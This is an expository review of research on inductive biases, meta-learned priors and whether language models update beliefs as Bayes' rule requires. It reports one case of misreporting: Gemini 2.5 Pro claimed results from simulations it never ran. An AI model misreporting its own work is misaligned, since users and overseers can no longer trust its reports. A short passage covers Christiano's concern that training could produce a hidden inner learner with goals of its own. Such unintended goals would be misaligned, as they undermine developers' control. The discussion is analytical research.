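Random programs and artificial languages resemble few of the problems that people face. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) took their tasks from a language model instead. They asked an early version of Anthropic's Claude to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then supply 20 plausible data points for each pair. This gave them about 10,000 tasks in which one quantity predicts another. They generated similar sets for sorting items into categories and for choosing between two options.

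About 75% of the relationships between quantities were linear, 12% were exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the lines sloped upwards and passed near zero. Jagadish and colleagues compared such statistics with those of real datasets and found them similar. They then meta-trained a transformer on the tasks and called the result ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

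ERMI reproduced many patterns in how people learn, across 15 experiments. Like people, it learned rising lines more easily than falling ones and guessed too low when extrapolating a line beyond the data. When people drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points, ERMI's squared distance from their drawings was 0.017 within the range of the data and 0.022 outside it. For a network meta-trained on a hand-written prior, the distances were 0.026 and 0.042. When people chose between two options, ERMI best explained the choices of an estimated 63% to 73% of participants, depending on the experiment.

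These scores measure resemblance to people rather than accuracy, and a hyper-rational learner would have no reason to copy the human habit of guessing too low. But the method shows how to get a prior for a domain without anyone writing it down, because a language model has learned a lot about which relationships are common. The prior can only be as good as the language model's knowledge of the world. It is also limited by the request, which in this case was for tasks suited to a psychology experiment.

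### A better prior that nobody chose

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately chose tasks that would produce a learner inside the network. In 2020 Paul Christiano argued that ordinary training might produce one without anyone intending it. A neural network's own prior is much worse than a person's, since it doesn't include logic or causal reasoning. A network that has to predict a wide range of data can therefore reduce its loss by learning a better prior and then using it to make predictions.

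The regret bound for mixtures suggests why this could happen. Suppose that describing a better learner takes 10,000 bits under the network's original prior, and that using it saves one bit per document. The savings then equal the length of the description after 10,000 documents, which is very few by the standards of pretraining. This is only an illustration, because gradient descent doesn't compare descriptions in this way and may never find such a learner.

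Christiano worried that the inner learner might generalise differently from people. It could also have goals of its own, which might not be the ones its developers intended. Good predictions on the training data wouldn't rule this out, since many priors fit the same data and differ only in their predictions about new cases.

Christiano proposed to make the better prior explicit. Let Z be a text that sets out background knowledge, such as rules of logic, facts about the world and advice on extending trends. People judge how plausible Z is, and how likely each known answer y is for a question x if Z is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. A search then looks for the Z with the highest value of

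log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z),

which is Bayes' rule with human judgement as the prior. For new questions, another network predicts what people would answer if they had this Z to consult. No person has to read the whole dataset, because each judgement concerns one example at a time. And people could read the finished Z, whereas the prior inside an ordinary network is hidden in its weights.

The scheme would be much harder to carry out than ordinary training. If people have to read and assess Z themselves, it must be short, which limits the system to roughly human performance. People would need AI systems to help them judge a longer Z. The networks that imitate human judgement are also trained, so they might contain unintended learners too. Christiano's proposal reduces the pressure to form such learners, because each network imitates judgements on the same kinds of questions it will later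 face, but they could still form.

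## Can better inductive biases be designed or found by automated search?

Engineers can give a network a better prior by choosing its training tasks, redesigning the network, or having a program search for a better design or learning rule. Redesign and automated search have both produced large gains, but each gain usually applies to only one kind of problem.

### Why convolution helps, and why transformers overtook it

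Convolution is the best-known bias that people have designed into networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. With a 3-by-3 filter w, the output at row i and column j of an image x is

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b),

where a and b each run from −1 to 1. The weights don't depend on i or j, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The layer also assumes that a pixel's neighbours matter more than distant pixels.

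These assumptions greatly reduce the data needed for training. A layer that connects every pixel of a 32-by-32 image to every output needs about a million weights, while the filter needs nine. The fully connected layer also has to learn to detect vertical edges separately at each position, whereas the filter learns from vertical edges at all positions.

A vision transformer assumes less about images than a convolutional network does. It cuts the image into patches and learns from data which patches to combine. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that vision transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on 1.3 million photographs, but better after training on 300 million.

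The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures suggests why a strong bias can help at first and hurt later. Suppose the right function has a weight of 2^−1,000 under a prior that matches convolution, and 2^−1,000,000 under a more flexible one. The two bounds on extra loss differ by 999,000 bits, which is about 100 bits per image over 10,000 images but only 0.003 bits per image over 300 million. If the convolutional network can't represent the best function, the loss per image from that limitation doesn't shrink with more data. These numbers are invented, and real networks only roughly resemble Bayesian mixtures.

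Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this pattern the "bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and more general methods that use more computation keep outperforming those programs. One of his examples was that convolutional networks had overtaken systems based on hand-designed image features. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolution.

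Even flexible networks need a bias, because the no-free-lunch theorems apply to them too. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) point out that a vision transformer still groups neighbouring pixels and applies the same weights to every patch. The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to prefer weak, general biases when data and computing power are plentiful, but it offers less guidance when data are scarce.

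### When a preference for simple functions hurts

Networks' preference for simple functions is one of their most general biases, but it doesn't suit every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, studied this preference by changing the activation function, the curve each unit applies to its weighted inputs. The usual choice, ReLU, favours smooth functions.

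They used a program to search for better curves. An inner loop trains a small network from new random weights with the current curve. An outer loop then adjusts the curve so that the trained network does better on held-out examples. The curve consists of straight lines between about 50 points, so it can take almost any shape.

The search found almost nothing better than ReLU on four standard image-classification datasets. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many networks already use.

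The results changed when networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, such as 8 for a picture of an 8. This is harder because a 3 and an 8 look alike but are five apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks with four hidden layers.

| Activation function | Handwritten digits | Clothes | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
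| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on photographs | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four datasets | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

The curve learned on photographs gains 6.5 points on photographs but loses 19.1 on handwritten digits. The curve learned on all four datasets gains only 0.4 points on average.

On 16 tables of real-world data, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and those with a separate function for each column sometimes did better. The best level of complexity varied from table to table.

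The largest gain came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% on new examples, while networks using one activation function learned on all 22 tasks averaged 61.5%. Functions learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across the whole set, so much of the benefit carried over to related tasks.

A preference for simplicity can also make a network rely on the wrong evidence. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which revealed the label. ReLU networks used only the digits, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted the preference towards the photographs, but with enough training the networks relied mainly on the digits again.

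Teney and colleagues measured a network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up how much the output rose and fell. By this measure, modular addition is complex because the answer keeps jumping back to zero, although a very short program computes it. The results are evidence against always preferring smooth functions, but not against preferring short programs. They come from small, basic networks, so they may not apply to large transformers.

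### Rewarding short descriptions

An alternative is to reward short descriptions directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a way to do this for transformers. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct outputs in as few bits as possible. She sends the weights h of a network, then the information Bob needs to recover the outputs from its predictions:

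message length = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ P(outputs | inputs, h).

Here α is a prior over weights that determines which networks take few bits to send. But most priors miss some regularities. For example, if α assigns a fixed number of bits to every non-zero weight, it doesn't use fewer bits for weights that follow a repeating pattern.

Shaw and colleagues prove that a suitable prior avoids this problem as the transformer's resources grow. In their construction, most of the weights turn the transformer into an interpreter, and the program it runs sits in a series of learned symbols placed before the input. A program of 500 bits then costs 500 bits plus a constant. With more layers and more memory, the transformer can run longer and more demanding programs. In the limit, the shortest message is as short as

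the minimum over all computable models f of K(f) − log₂ P(outputs | inputs, f),

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Shaw and colleagues caution that real transformers and datasets are finite, so the constant may matter.

They also built a version that works with gradient descent. Groups of weights share a few preferred values, and the penalty on a weight is small if it lies close to one of them. They tested it on parity (whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd).

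| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Correct in training | Correct on sequences of unfamiliar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would get half the answers right, so the networks that started from random weights had learned very little that applied to other lengths. The objective worked as intended, since it scored the hand-set solution as more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. In a smaller experiment, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the preferred values, which had merged into one, so the network lost most of the saving from grouping its weights.

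As with Musat's theorem about weight decay, a better objective only helps if training can find the weights it favours.

### Small networks for abstract puzzles

Some small networks have learned from very little data on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet introduced together with his measure of intelligence. Each puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as extending a green line until it reaches a red one. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right.

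*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights that trains only on the puzzle it must solve. It starts with random weights and learns to produce all the known grids from a noisy input. Its loss is the number of bits the input must carry plus the number needed to correct the output. The loss doesn't constrain the missing grid, so the network fills it in using the short description it found for the known grids.

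In one puzzle, the colour of a box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After training, the input contained little besides the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched colours to directions.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmark's annual competition. A convolutional network trained separately on each of the same puzzles solved 0.75%.

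It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from compression. The loss doesn't count the 76,000 weights, which would take up more space than a typical puzzle even at one bit each. Liao and Gu also describe their architecture as "heavily engineered". Swapping colours, rotating the grids or reordering the examples changes the network's computations in the corresponding way. Special layers shift patterns by one cell or extend them along a line. Liao and Gu developed these features using the public training puzzles. The convolutional network had neither the special architecture nor the compression objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

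*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights in two layers. The model applies these layers repeatedly, alternately revising an internal state and a proposed answer. Trained only on puzzles, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than most large language models at the time.

On ARC-AGI-1, the repeated rounds may matter mainly during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that one trained TRM, given a single guess per puzzle, solved 38.25% of the puzzles after the first round and 40.5% after the last.

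In 2026 a simpler design did better. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states with one state s, which changes according to

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × (new output).

The rate a ranges from 1 to 1/49 in different parts of the state. The fast parts hold only the latest output, while the slow parts average over dozens of outputs. The network's answer comes only from the slow half.

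Glass and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 altered copies of each. It solved 91.2% of new puzzles. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. Both versions had the same data and number of weights, so the 36-point difference on new puzzles came from the inductive bias alone.

Hu and colleagues argue that ARC puzzles are mostly about vision, since many of their rules involve reflection, symmetry or gravity. They trained a vision transformer with 18 million weights on 400 public ARC tasks, with 1,000 extra examples for each, and trained it further on each new puzzle before it answered. A basic version solved 26.8% of the puzzles. Giving it the row and column of every cell added 16.2 points. Treating small blocks of cells as units, and moving and resizing the grids during training, added another 11.5 points.

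| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | not reported |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' single-state model | same as TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' vision transformer | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' combination of several networks | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% |

People average about 60% on ARC-AGI-1. The Universal Reasoning Model, which is related to TRM but larger, scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with one guess per puzzle. It used twice as many layers as TRM and twice as many passes through the data. Systems based on language models were already doing better in 2025, when one that used Grok-4 scored 79.6% and 29.4% on the two benchmarks. Large models have since moved much further ahead.

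Hu and colleagues' experiment shows how valuable visual assumptions are on these puzzles. It doesn't show that TRM works for the same reason, but TRM also trains on altered copies of each puzzle, from which it learns that certain changes don't affect the rule. In all these systems, people who knew what the puzzles look like supplied part of the solution. Chollet's measure would count that knowledge as a prior and give less credit for the score. The use of that knowledge also limits what we can infer from the results about learning in other domains.

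Even a plausible assumption can be wrong. TRM's original code for a maze-solving task added rotated and reflected copies of each training maze and its shortest path. But a maze can have several equally short paths, and the program that produced the answers chose among them by a fixed rule that the rotated paths didn't follow. Accuracy fell from 84.6% without the copies to 11.7% with them. When Glass and colleagues recalculated the path for every copy, TRM reached 94.5%.

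### Learning rules found by machine

A program can also search for the rule by which a network learns, as Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2025. In most reinforcement-learning algorithms, people specify what the agent should predict, usually its future reward, and how those predictions should change its behaviour. Oh and colleagues used a second network to determine much of this. It takes in a stretch of the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and produces targets towards which the agent adjusts its predictions and choices. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so the search can discover any helpful use for them.

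Many agents learned different games with the same rule, and an outer loop adjusted the second network to increase the agents' reward. The rule found using 57 Atari games beat the best hand-designed algorithms on those games. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, which the search had not used. Searching over a larger and more varied set of environments produced a rule that transferred better.

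This is some of the best evidence that automated search can improve learning beyond the tasks it searched on. But the tests used simulated environments with clear rewards. The search also used a great deal of play before any new task began, much as meta-training does.

### Faster training or more learning per example?

Other searches only make training faster, without changing what a model learns from the same text. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that do best in automatic tests. It made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%.

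If training takes N examples and each costs c to process, the total cost is N × c. Halving N or c saves the same amount of money, but only reducing the number of examples needed helps when no more data exist. A hospital with records of 200 patients with a rare disease gains little from faster computation, but it could gain a lot from a method that learns more from each record.

Teney and colleagues' experiments show both kinds of improvement: less computation and better generalization. On one addition task, a network with a learned activation function reached high accuracy about ten times faster than one with ReLU, using the same examples. On the algorithmic tasks, accuracy on new examples rose from 19.9% to 61.5% with the same training data.

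More efficient computation can still improve learning indirectly by making more of it practical. When Glass and colleagues ran their network for 64 rounds on each Sudoku instead of 16, its score rose from 91.2% to 96.7% without any new data.

AI systems now do a growing share of the research that could bring either kind of gain. Musat, for example, used language models extensively to construct the proofs about weight decay. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures who led the work rather than what it achieved, so it doesn't show whether new models learn more from each example. Testing that would require training models with old and new methods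 on the same data and with the same computing power, as Glass and colleagues did with their puzzles.

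## Do today's language models update beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

Language models don't reliably follow Bayes' rule when they have to answer immediately. Their probabilities drift in predictable directions, are inconsistent between conversations, and differ greatly from the exact posteriors researchers have calculated. Most of this error disappears on small problems if the prompt states the prior and the model can reason or run code before it answers.

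Researchers use coherence tests to check whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, and posterior tests to compare those beliefs with what Bayes' rule gives from a stated prior. A perfectly coherent model can fail a posterior test because it started from a different prior.

### Beliefs that drift

A Bayesian learner can expect its beliefs to change, but it can't expect them to rise on average, or to fall. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the learner gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. It then expects heads on the next toss with probability 3/4. Heads would raise the probability of the two-headed coin to 2/3, and tails would lower it to 0. The average of the two is

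3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2,

exactly where the learner started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the average had come out at 0.6, the learner would already have had reason to believe 0.6.

The average is taken over what the learner itself expects to see, so the test works even when nobody knows the right answer. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied it to language models in 2024, using simple artificial data such as coin tosses and numbers drawn from a bell curve. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian in general.

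In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary quiz questions. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the input for the next. If a model first gives option A a probability of 60%, its later probabilities for A, averaged over the answers it might give in between, should also be 60%. On common-sense questions, Llama's average shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. A level average is necessary but not sufficient for the beliefs to be a martingale.

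The drift also lowered accuracy. Llama got 78% of the common-sense questions right when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long run of repetitions. When they started the run with five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while a model reasons. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, three kinds of problem: forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score M is the slope of the line that best fits

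change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

For a martingale, M is zero on average. A positive M means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. With M = 0.1, for example, beliefs that start at 0.8 and 0.3 move 0.05 further apart in one step.

M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking for critical thinking barely reduced M, which averaged 0.072 across all set-ups with that instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. Set-ups with scores further from zero tended to produce less accurate predictions.

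A coherent forecaster could also get a positive score, because He and colleagues averaged over real questions instead of over the model's own expectations. If it started out too cautious, it would tend to move further in the direction it leaned. Random errors in the ratings would make the score too low, because rating a starting belief too high makes the following change look too small. All six models date from before mid-2025, and the study did not systematically examine models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

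### Contradictions between conversations

A model can also contradict itself without any new reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of future events and checked whether a bookmaker could build a Dutch book from the answers. A bookmaker could do so if, for instance, a model rated a film more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. The researchers also checked whether the probabilities of rival outcomes summed to 1 and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability.

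When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the answers broke the rule being tested for nearly every model. When related questions were asked in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the laws of probability but do not keep the same beliefs across conversations. Even within one conversation, a model can give a poor first answer and then make its second answer consistent with it.

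### An exact posterior from 86 million programs

Testing a model's posterior requires a prior for which the correct posterior can be computed. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) uses a version of Solomonoff induction small enough to compute. Its programs run on a machine with a tape of bits and five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, begin a loop and end a loop. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, with a limit of 1,024 steps each, and gave more weight to shorter and faster programs. As in Solomonoff induction, programs that conflict with the examples are removed, and the probability of an answer is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that produce it.

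Ozelim and Zenil tested the language models on two kinds of task. In one, the models were given up to eight inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicted its output for a new input. In the other, they were given a program's output one bit at a time and predicted whether a 0, a 1 or the end would come next. Ozelim and Zenil scored how closely the models' probabilities matched the posterior, from 0 for the worst possible predictor to 1 for an exact match. A random-keystroke predictor, which assigns probability 1/3 to each of 0, 1 and "end" at every step, scores 1/2.

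They tested 105 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. The models ranged from 0.8 billion to 675 billion weights and included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Only 81 configurations, covering 46 models, provided usable probabilities.

| | Exact posterior | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% after four examples, 100% after five | 62% on average after eight, 92% for the best |
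| Match with the posterior | 1 | below 1/2 for 45 of 46 models |
| Solved tasks lost again | one for every nine gained, all later recovered | one for every two gained |

A model can therefore choose the right answer and still give it the wrong probability. GPT-5.6 answered 86% of the final questions correctly but scored only 0.33 for its probabilities. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o did better on both measures, with 92% and 0.43. The one exception among the 46 models, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51, about the same as random keystrokes.

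The errors suggest that the models often copied surface patterns. About 41% of wrong answers repeated an output from the examples word for word, and this share reached 70% after eight examples. Only 2.8% of wrong answers were the most probable answer under the exact posterior, so an excessive preference for simple programs doesn't explain the errors. In 69 of the 81 configurations, the model's probabilities were further from the posterior after one example than with none.

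The lost tasks are more revealing than the scores because they depend less on the choice of prior. These tasks contain no noise, so a new example can only eliminate false programs, and the probability of the true program never falls. A Bayesian learner can still switch from the right answer to a wrong one for a while if an example eliminates false programs that had supported the right answer. But once all its remaining programs agree on an answer, it never switches again. The language models often did not settle this way. Of the tasks that a configuration had solved at some point, it got 24% wrong after eight examples.

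Larger models answered more accurately but did not match the posterior more closely. Across 32 models of known size, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.39, while the correlation between size and closeness to the posterior was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few models, a moderate link between size and closeness remains possible. Training models to follow instructions made the match worse in both families where Ozelim and Zenil could compare models before and after it. The match fell from 0.47 to 0.39 in one family and from 0.45 to 0.31 in the other.

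### What the gap doesn't prove

Ozelim and Zenil stress that the models were not given the prior. The prompt specified only that one fixed program had produced the data, not the machine or the weights, and a sensible reader could have quite different expectations about what such a program would print. The gap from the posterior therefore combines a difference in priors with any errors in updating, so it does not prove irrationality. Separating the two would require repeating the test with a prompt that fully describes the machine and the prior.

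The choice of tasks also distorts the comparison. Ozelim and Zenil selected outputs of three to eight bits, but the posterior gives a lot of probability to shorter ones. It gives "end" an average probability of 82% at the second position, where none of the selected outputs can end. As a result, the posterior predicted the outputs worse than random keystrokes did, with an average loss of 2.65 bits per symbol against 1.59. Disagreement about endings accounts for 89% of the models' measured distance from the posterior on this kind of task. Without the endings, 69 of 80 configurations are still further from the posterior than random keystrokes, but the ranking of the models changes almost completely. The findings about size and instruction training are therefore mostly about when a model predicts that an output will end.

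The log(1/w) bound for mixtures allows a check that doesn't depend on this particular prior. A mixture that gave the true program weight w would lose at most log₂(1/w) bits on that program's output. In 86.7% of the cases, the language model lost more than 10 bits within nine predictions, so a mixture with the same losses must have given the true program a weight below one in a thousand. Some priors would give it that little weight, since there are many programs.

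The language models lost more than 20 bits in 39.3% of cases. These losses are harder to excuse because random keystrokes, which ignore the data, lose only log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per prediction, and at most 14.3 bits over nine predictions. Most of these large losses also come from endings, since only 8.4% of cases exceed 20 bits if we count just the choice between 0 and 1.

Finally, most of the leading models had to answer with little or no reasoning, because their providers reveal probabilities only in that mode.

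### With a stated prior and time to reason

Filbry and colleagues removed both of these handicaps in a game called ProteinWorld. The model chooses up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it has. The prompt gives the prior and the probability of each result for each protein, so only one posterior is correct.

Without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. Each of the five models tested this way ended up giving the true protein, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that support it came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B found the protein as well as the ideal Bayesian did. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

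A harder version has no exact formula, so the model has to estimate the probabilities by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need to simulate, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions to test coherence over a longer series of updates. They calculated a posterior from the model's own estimates of how likely each animal was to produce each answer, then compared it with the model's overall belief after several answers. The two soon diverged without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning.

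These results are consistent with Ozelim and Zenil's if models can apply Bayes' rule as a written calculation but don't apply it reliably in the quick computation behind each token. The successes come from small problems, with 40 runs in each game. They also relied on a prompt that supplied the hypotheses and probabilities, or on a procedure that managed the list of animals. A hyper-rational learner would usually have to come up with good hypotheses and a good prior itself.

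### Can training repair the fault?

Training can make a model's quick answers more Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user prefers. It must infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

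One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong. The version trained on the recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model barely exceeded one in three, the rate for guessing.

Training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations works better than training on the true choices, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the user wants the cheapest of three flights. In ten such cases, the true choice is that flight about seven times and another about three times, while the assistant recommends it every time. With unlimited data, log-loss training on the true choices should lead to the same recommendation. With limited data, the assistant's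 answers are less noisy, which probably explains much of the difference.

The Bayesian version also behaved more like a Bayesian when it was wrong, giving an average of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then fitted simple formulas that estimate the assistant's beliefs about the user from the network's internal activity. These formulas worked better on the Bayesian version, especially in its middle layers. Feeding the estimated beliefs into an exact calculation showed that the Bayesian version recommended about as well as its beliefs allowed. The version trained on true choices held more information about the user than it used. Copying beliefs into it from the Bayesian version improved its recommendations, but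 not to the Bayesian version's level. So the Bayesian training improved both the beliefs and their use.

All four of their test sets involve flights, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks. Linlu Qiu and colleagues, who designed the task and trained the models, had reported that the training also helped with other recommendations, such as hotels, but those tasks still require the model to infer a person's tastes from choices.

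Some evidence suggests that training for coherence also transfers. Kim and colleagues trained models, using only common-sense questions, to make their first answers match the average of their later ones, and the drift also fell on two other sets of quiz questions. The training doesn't use the correct answers, so it can make a false belief more stable. It improved the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy in most cases. Neither study shows that training on one kind of problem produces Bayesian updating in general.

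### Solomonoff induction or lossy compression?

Researchers also disagree about what these models approximate. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training moves a model towards the universal prior and that its predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument turns the model into a family of programs:

1. A language model can compress a text. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits.
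2. A program can restore the text from this code by running the model, and then continue it with random choices that depend on a number called a seed.
3. Each seed gives a different program. Adding up 2^(−length) over all of them gives a quantity M̄(x), which can't exceed Solomonoff's M(x) because M includes these programs along with all the others.
4. Training lowers the log loss and shortens the code, so M̄(x) rises towards M(x).

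If a model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of 1/2, the code for the text takes 100 bits. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the code takes about 15 bits, and the programs' weight grows by a factor of about 2^85. Wan and Mei also show that predicting the next token from M̄ gives roughly the model's own probabilities.

But M̄ can rise without coming close to M. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim object that the programs outside this family may together still have most of the weight. They point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M.

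The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. The construction would also work for a predictor that treats every token as a coin toss, and M̄ would then reproduce those coin tosses. Wan and Mei also build the trained model into the reference machine, so its billions of weights don't count towards the length of any program. Sterkenburg's objection that every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's under some choice of machine applies here.

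Zenil and colleagues see language models as lossy compressors, which capture statistical regularities in their data and discard the rest. Log loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training data, whatever that is. The objective doesn't list programs or give shorter ones more weight. They accept that a network could learn to do so, but this would have to come from the architecture or the choice of data. Grau-Moya and colleagues, for example, used the data, training on the output of random programs.

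The design of transformers doesn't settle whether they follow Bayes' rule, either. Their central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, much as a Bayesian averages over hypotheses. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives assumptions under which this average is exactly a Bayesian estimate. Even then, the average may lose information needed to predict the next token, or the network's final step may use the average badly.

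Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, and compared them with a simple rule that only counts symbols. After n symbols, of which s were 1s, the rule gives another 1 a probability of (s + 1/2)/(n + 3/2). If a Bayesian mixture gives this rule a prior weight of 0.1, its total log loss can exceed the rule's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on any sequence. After 24 symbols, every language model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model trailed the rule by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

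The 3.3-bit limit assumes that the mixture gives the counting rule a weight of 0.1. With a smaller weight, the mixture could trail the rule by more. When Zenil and colleagues extended the sequences to 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the rule, as would a mixture that gave the rule a weight between 2^−7 and 2^−13. Three others kept falling further behind, which a mixture that includes the rule could not do indefinitely. The test also ignored any probability the models gave to tokens other than the three digits, which reached 83% for one model.

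These measurements are good evidence that language models do not closely match a prior that favours short programs, at least on bare strings of digits. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary text, because a network trained on text with log loss should approach the Bayesian mixture for that text, in which random programs hardly feature. Whether such a mixture is a good prior for a new domain depends on how much the domain has in common with what people write about.

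## Do models' choices become more consistent as they grow more capable?

More capable language models rank outcomes more consistently when researchers average each model's answers to many simple choices. Individual answers can still change when the options are reordered, and on hard problems a larger model's mistakes are sometimes more random than a smaller one's.

### The money pump

A single set of numbers can describe the preferences of an agent that maximises expected utility. These preferences are complete, meaning the agent either prefers one of any two options or values them equally. They are also transitive, so if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

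In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts describes an agent with circular preferences. It prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple and pays a cent to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs in a similar way.

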